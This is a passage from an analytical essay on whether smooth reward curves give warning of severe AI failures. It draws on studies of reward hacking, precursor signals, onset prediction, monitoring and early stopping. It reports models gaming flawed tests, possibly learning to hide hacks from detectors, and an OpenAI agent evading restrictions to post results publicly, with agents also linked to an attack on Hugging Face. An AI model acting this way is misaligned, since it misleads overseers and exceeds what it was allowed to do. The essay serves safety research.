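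Other results suggest that models can learn to cheat without misbehaving more in other ways. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues accidentally combined the synthetic documents with the prompts. GPT-OSS 120B then learned to cheat, but its average misbehaviour fell. GPT-OSS 120B and Kimi K2.5 also learned to cheat often after reinforcement learning without synthetic documents on more varied coding tasks, but they showed almost no misbehaviour on broader tests.

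This replication provides little evidence about how abruptly the misbehaviour appears. Golechha and colleagues tested every saved checkpoint for only one run, of Olmo 7B. For the others, they chose a single checkpoint just after cheating peaked. Comparing that checkpoint with a model that never cheated can show a difference, but not whether the change was sudden or gradual, or whether the misbehaviour began before, with or after the cheating.

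One run of Olmo 32B learned to cheat using the exploits but stopped later in training, so a change that spreads quickly through a model's answers isn't necessarily permanent.

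## What smooth curves can still say about severe failures

Someone who accepts that averages hide rare failures could still find smooth reward curves reassuring. They could argue that mild failures, such as padded answers, and severe ones, such as sabotage, both come from training against a flawed proxy, and that the harm grows continuously as optimization continues. They would also have to assume that developers measure something that grows with the harm, and check it often enough to stop in time. On these assumptions, a gentle decline in the gold reward would come long before severe harm.

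The argument needs all four premises to be true. If each had an 80% probability and they were independent, the probability that all four are true would be about 41%.

### Who expects gradual failure

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post from about March 2025, takes a similar position on AI progress in general. OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a single discontinuous moment, but now sees it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If progress is gradual, it argues, developers can learn to make each new system safe by studying the one before it. OpenAI therefore releases models in stages and studies how people use them. It also warns that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive".

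*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) assumes that general capabilities will grow fairly smoothly with computing power, research effort and data, partly because large jumps have been rare in other technologies. Capabilities could still jump relative to calendar time if those inputs grew fast enough. The assumption is about capabilities, so it doesn't directly imply that AI systems' failures will be gradual.

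Critics doubt that OpenAI's view justifies its plans. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the post favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). In *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, asks what OpenAI means by "continuous" and argues that the plan relies on assumptions OpenAI hasn't proven.

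In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, the AI safety researcher John Wentworth argues that training on human feedback makes it "far more likely that a future catastrophic error will have no warning signs". He compares this to a software executive paying developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers fix some errors but also stop the program from reporting others. By the same logic, training removes the faults that human raters notice and leaves the ones they overlook.

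Wentworth thinks the failure itself can be gradual. One of his examples is leaded petrol, which did its damage over decades and which no short laboratory test would have caught. He also quotes Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, who describes a world where people gradually lose influence to systems that optimize easily measured goals, perhaps without a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. A smooth curve is therefore compatible with a third possibility, gradual harm that nobody corrects.

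### Do mild and severe failures share a cause?

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) provide some evidence for a common cause in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They looked for something a model learns before it starts to hack. They trained the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming contest problems, using an incomplete set of tests with three loopholes. A complete set of tests supplied the gold reward. They counted an answer as a hack if it scored at least 80% on the incomplete tests and less than 10% on the complete ones.

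At each checkpoint, they also showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each program solved the problem, whether it would pass the tests, and how it got around them. Two other AI models graded the replies from 0 to 5. The precursor score is the share of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

Beigi and colleagues measured how often each checkpoint gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to code. The precursor score accounted for 77% of the variation in this rate between checkpoints, and it rose about 45 steps before the rate did. This is what one would expect if hacking and wider misbehaviour have a common source.

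However, many things rise during training. Beigi and colleagues argue that the 45-step lead distinguishes their explanation from a shared time trend, but one quantity can rise before another without affecting it. Their evidence is better for hacking itself, because removing the precursor's directions from the model's internal activations lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary coding only fell from 61% to 59%. They acknowledge that the results outside programming are correlations.

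A developer who tracks only a common, mild failure can also miss the failure that matters. In one of the coding environments that Deng and colleagues used, the model could see the example tests. Incorrect programs that happened to pass these tests were fairly common. Programs that simply listed the expected outputs were much rarer, but they came to dominate training.

The first premise is therefore plausible for different exploits of the same grader. It has much less support for failures with other causes, such as a rare prompt that nobody included in training.

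### Does harm grow continuously?

The second premise is false if it means the harm from each failure must grow gradually. Pan and colleagues' larger networks switched to a different strategy, and a server break-in either succeeds or doesn't. A defender of the premise can reply that only the probability of a severe failure has to grow continuously. In the earlier example of drift toward Rasmussen's boundary, every accident is a complete failure, but the daily chance of an accident rises smoothly.

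This reply makes the second premise more plausible but the third less plausible. Developers have to detect a change in a small probability, perhaps from one in a million to one in 100,000, and the average gold reward is poorly suited to that.

A continuous rise can also be too steep to be useful if developers take large steps. In the earlier example of a 20-step break-in, a company that tests only the agents with 80% and 97% reliability per step sees the success rate jump from about 1% to 54%. If it also tests agents at 85%, 90% and 94%, it sees success rates of 4%, 12% and 29%. This is a good argument for smaller steps, but they help only if somebody thinks to test for the attack.

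### Signs that come before the hacking

Beigi and colleagues' main training run gives the third premise some support. Several quantities changed well before hacking became common.

| Approximate training step | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 | The model began to judge whether programs were correct |
| 47 | It began to predict whether the flawed tests would accept them |
| 100 | The pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 49% |
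| 103 | The model began to explain how exploits worked |
| 124 | The precursor score reached 35% |
| 164 | Hacks reached 25% of answers and stayed there |

The precursor score therefore provided a warning about 40 steps ahead. The exact lead depends on the two thresholds, but Beigi and colleagues say the order is the same for nearby values.

The gold reward began to fall even earlier, around step 100, some 60 steps before the hacking became common. Beigi and colleagues don't make this comparison, but it is a point in favour of reward curves, because in this case an ordinary peak came before the severe failure. In between, many answers passed the flawed tests but only partly satisfied the complete ones, so a milder failure did come first. A developer would have needed a few more steps to be sure that the decline was real. The larger obstacle is that developers often have no complete set of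 tests, and would probably train on it if they did.

The precursor score also provided information that the visible hack rate did not. Among checkpoints where hacks made up less than 5% of answers, the hack rate 20 steps later was 5% if the precursor score was low, 18% if it was in the middle range and 37% if it was high. Checkpoints with a low score that already hacked 15% to 30% of the time reached only 25%.

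Warning times were shorter once a model had learned to hack. At step 180, when about 40% of the model's answers were hacks, Beigi and colleagues copied it and closed two of the three loopholes in each copy. Each copy switched to the remaining loophole. Its ability to explain that exploit rose 12, 15 or 17 steps before it used the exploit more, depending on the loophole.

In another copy, the researchers replaced the flawed tests with the complete ones. The hack rate fell from 40% to 6% within 20 steps and then to 3%, but the precursor score stayed near 73%. After 80 steps, they brought back the flawed tests. The hack rate then took 22 steps to reach 25% again, compared with 164 the first time.

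During those 80 steps, a reward curve would have shown a recovery, but the model was still much closer to hacking than a new model would have been. Correcting the reward didn't undo what the model had learned, though loading an early checkpoint would have.

This result also limits what a developer can infer from the precursor score. A score of 73% accompanied a hack rate of 40% in one case and 3% in another. A conscientious code reviewer would also score high, since the questions test whether someone understands an exploit. The score seems to measure what a model could readily do if hacking were rewarded, which is useful to know but doesn't predict what it will do next.

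Other proposed warning signs have weaker support or a different purpose. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) found that signs of hacking often appear in a model's activations before the final output. This warning comes within a single response, so it could help stop an answer but doesn't show where a training run is heading. The experiments also used only one benchmark for reward hacking.

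Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, claims that a model's strategy breaks down about 15 steps before its reward falls. In a search agent, the sign was a sudden rise in the number of searches per question. But the claim rests on four failed runs. One crashed, one ran out of memory, and one learned nothing, so it had little reward to lose. Logging the number of searches is easy and sensible, but these runs don't establish a reliable 15-step warning, and they concern failed training rather than severe harm.

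The most serious objection to the third premise is that optimization can improve the measurement while making the unmeasured part worse. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested language-model agents in gridworlds, which are simple simulated environments, with a visible reward and a separate, hidden safety score. Training on the visible reward reliably raised it, but the hidden score didn't improve and sometimes fell, a result similar to Wentworth's dashboard example.

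Developers can measure something they don't train on, as Beigi and colleagues did, but the choice of measurement still matters. Direct questions revealed that the model understood exploits, but about a third of that understanding was missing from its written reasoning. A developer who read only the reasoning would have underestimated how much the model understood.

### Checking in time

Whether the fourth premise holds depends partly on how early a warning sign appears and how often a developer checks for it. Suppose the sign appears 40 steps before hacking takes over, and the developer checks every 100 steps. There is a 40% chance that a check falls within those 40 steps. If the sign appears only 12 steps before, the chance is 12%. A developer who checks every 20 steps would always catch the 40-step warning with at least 20 steps left, but would miss the 12-step warning 40% of the time.

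It would be better to know the timing before training starts. SimHack, the simulator that Deng and colleagues published in October 2026, tries to predict it. They define onset as the first step at which at least half of the sampled answers are hacks. For each training problem, the simulator keeps the probabilities S of three outcomes: a correct program, a hack or anything else. It repeatedly draws a batch of outcomes and updates the probabilities. In simplified form,

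new S ∝ α × old S + β.

Here α strengthens or weakens existing tendencies, and β adds new ones, including hacks that spread from other problems. Both depend on the batch. Simulating many runs gives a range of likely onset times.

How often a model hacks before training isn't enough to predict when hacking will take over. Some models that hacked more at the start took longer to reach onset. Onset also depends on the training setup. It came earlier when the model wrote more answers per problem, probably because a rare exploit then had more chances to appear. It also came earlier when training started with easy problems than with many other problem orders.

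Deng and colleagues fitted SimHack to ten runs of a model with 0.6 billion parameters, then used it to predict onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight recipes. Its average error in predicting the median onset was 11.3%. Estimating the median from five real runs of the same recipe gave an average error of 23.5%. For one recipe both errors were zero, probably because its runs never reached onset and the last step was recorded instead. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error was 12.9%.

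SimHack's advantage was smaller for early onsets, which matter more for safety. On a measure of error for the earliest fifth of runs, it scored 7.9%, compared with 8.3% for the five real runs.

The predictions were good enough to help delay hacking. Deng and colleagues used the simulator to choose four orderings of the problems, and on average hacking became dominant 96.6% later than with four standard orderings. But the method needs earlier runs on the same set of problems and a detector for the exploit, so it can't predict the onset of a hack that nobody has thought of. They also tested it only on two small Qwen3 models.

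Developers depend on noticing unforeseen failures while a model is in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case that supports the fourth premise. OpenAI gave some of its staff access to a model that could work alone for long periods, and monitored it. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often looked for a way around it. Existing evaluations had missed the problem. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the incidents, and added a monitor that follows a whole session instead of judging each action separately. It then restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

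The same case shows why noticing quickly may not be enough. In one incident, the model got past its restrictions and posted a result on a public website, despite instructions to share it only inside the company. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the idea and used it. This did no obvious harm, since the result was an improvement to a public benchmark. If the post had contained a stolen password or a dangerous recipe, withdrawing it would have come too late.

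OpenAI published this account on the day it identified its own agents as the likely Hugging Face attackers, which was four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. OpenAI's checks worked in one case but not the other, so the fourth premise depends heavily on how closely a company watches each system and how fast that system can do damage.

### How much a smooth curve should change anyone's mind

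We can treat a reward curve as evidence by asking how likely it would be under each of two hypotheses. One is *gradual danger*, in which severe failures become more likely slowly enough to give usable warning, and the other is *abrupt danger*, in which they don't. Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of a smooth average curve is 0.95 under gradual danger and 0.90 under abrupt danger. The probability under abrupt danger is high because averages, rare failures and coarse scores can all hide it.

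For someone who starts out undecided, the probability of gradual danger after seeing a smooth curve is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 0.51.

The curve has moved them by about one percentage point. A best-of-n curve should move them even less, because the method makes a smooth average almost certain under both hypotheses. A smooth curve also doesn't help distinguish gradual danger that people correct from the kind Christiano describes, since it is equally likely under both.

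More smooth curves would help if they were independent, but with these numbers it would take 41 of them to raise the probability of gradual danger from 50% to 90%. Real reward curves are far from independent, because most come from similar experiments with the same blind spots.

A jump in the curve would be more informative. With the same numbers, a jump has a probability of 0.05 under gradual danger and 0.10 under abrupt danger, so seeing one would raise the probability of abrupt danger from 50% to 67%.

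To distinguish the hypotheses better, researchers need an observation that one of them predicts and the other doesn't. In a sealed environment with simulated targets, they could train a model capable of manipulating its grader and record the harm in each episode instead of an average score. Before each new stretch of training, they would forecast how often severe episodes will occur. If the forecast has an 80% chance of succeeding under gradual danger and a 20% chance under abrupt danger, one success raises an undecided person's confidence in gradual danger from 50% to 80%, and two independent successes raise it to 94%. A single failure would instead lower it from 50% to 20%.

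Such an experiment would still test only the kinds of harm the researchers had simulated. The forecasting methods exist, but nobody seems to have applied them to successive checkpoints of an overoptimized model.

### Margins and visible boundaries

Rasmussen distrusted added safety margins because people adapt and use them up. He preferred to identify the boundary, make it visible to the people who work near it, and let them practise coping there. He thought working close to a known boundary could be safer than requiring a very large margin, because pressure tends to wear it down unpredictably.

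Stopping training early is a margin of this kind. Suppose a team knows of one run in which hacking took over at step 164, and decides to stop at step 80. Nothing goes wrong, so the team stops the next run at step 100 and the one after that at step 120. Meanwhile, it starts to sample 64 answers per problem instead of 16. If Deng and colleagues' results apply, this makes hacking start earlier. In that case, both changes shrink the margin, while every successful run makes it look larger than it is.

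A team can also loosen a KL limit whenever it seems to be holding back progress. Even if the limit stays fixed, one that was safe for one model and grader may be too loose for the next, since KL divergence measures distance from the starting model, not distance to an exploit.

Rasmussen's approach would tie both safeguards to a measured boundary. A team could let several test runs continue until hacking takes over, and record the step and the KL divergence each time. It would set its limits below the earliest onset and repeat the measurement whenever the model, the grader or the recipe changed. It could also stop on a warning sign, such as a fall in gold reward on a small set of carefully checked answers, instead of at a fixed step. This would take more work than choosing a round number, and the limits would apply only to exploits the team can detect.

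The team could practice by taking a copy of the model past the boundary in a sealed environment and rehearsing the response. It could find out how long its monitors take to raise an alarm, and whether it can stop every agent, cancel their passwords and load an older checkpoint. OpenAI did part of this when it replayed some of the earlier incidents with its new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity.

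Beigi and colleagues' results suggest that a team should discard any copy of a model that it has trained past the boundary, even if further training seems to have corrected it. Their model appeared to have stopped hacking, but it started again in 22 steps.

Rasmussen's advice to make the boundary visible to the people near it also needs one change, because it relies on their wanting to avoid an accident. A model trained on a flawed reward has no such reason to keep away, and in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, the model learned what the tests failed to check before it exploited those gaps. Developers should therefore be able to see the boundary, but training shouldn't reward the model for its readings on the instruments they use to monitor it. Deng and colleagues warn that when developers build a hack detector into the reward, the model may learn to hide its hacks from the detector.
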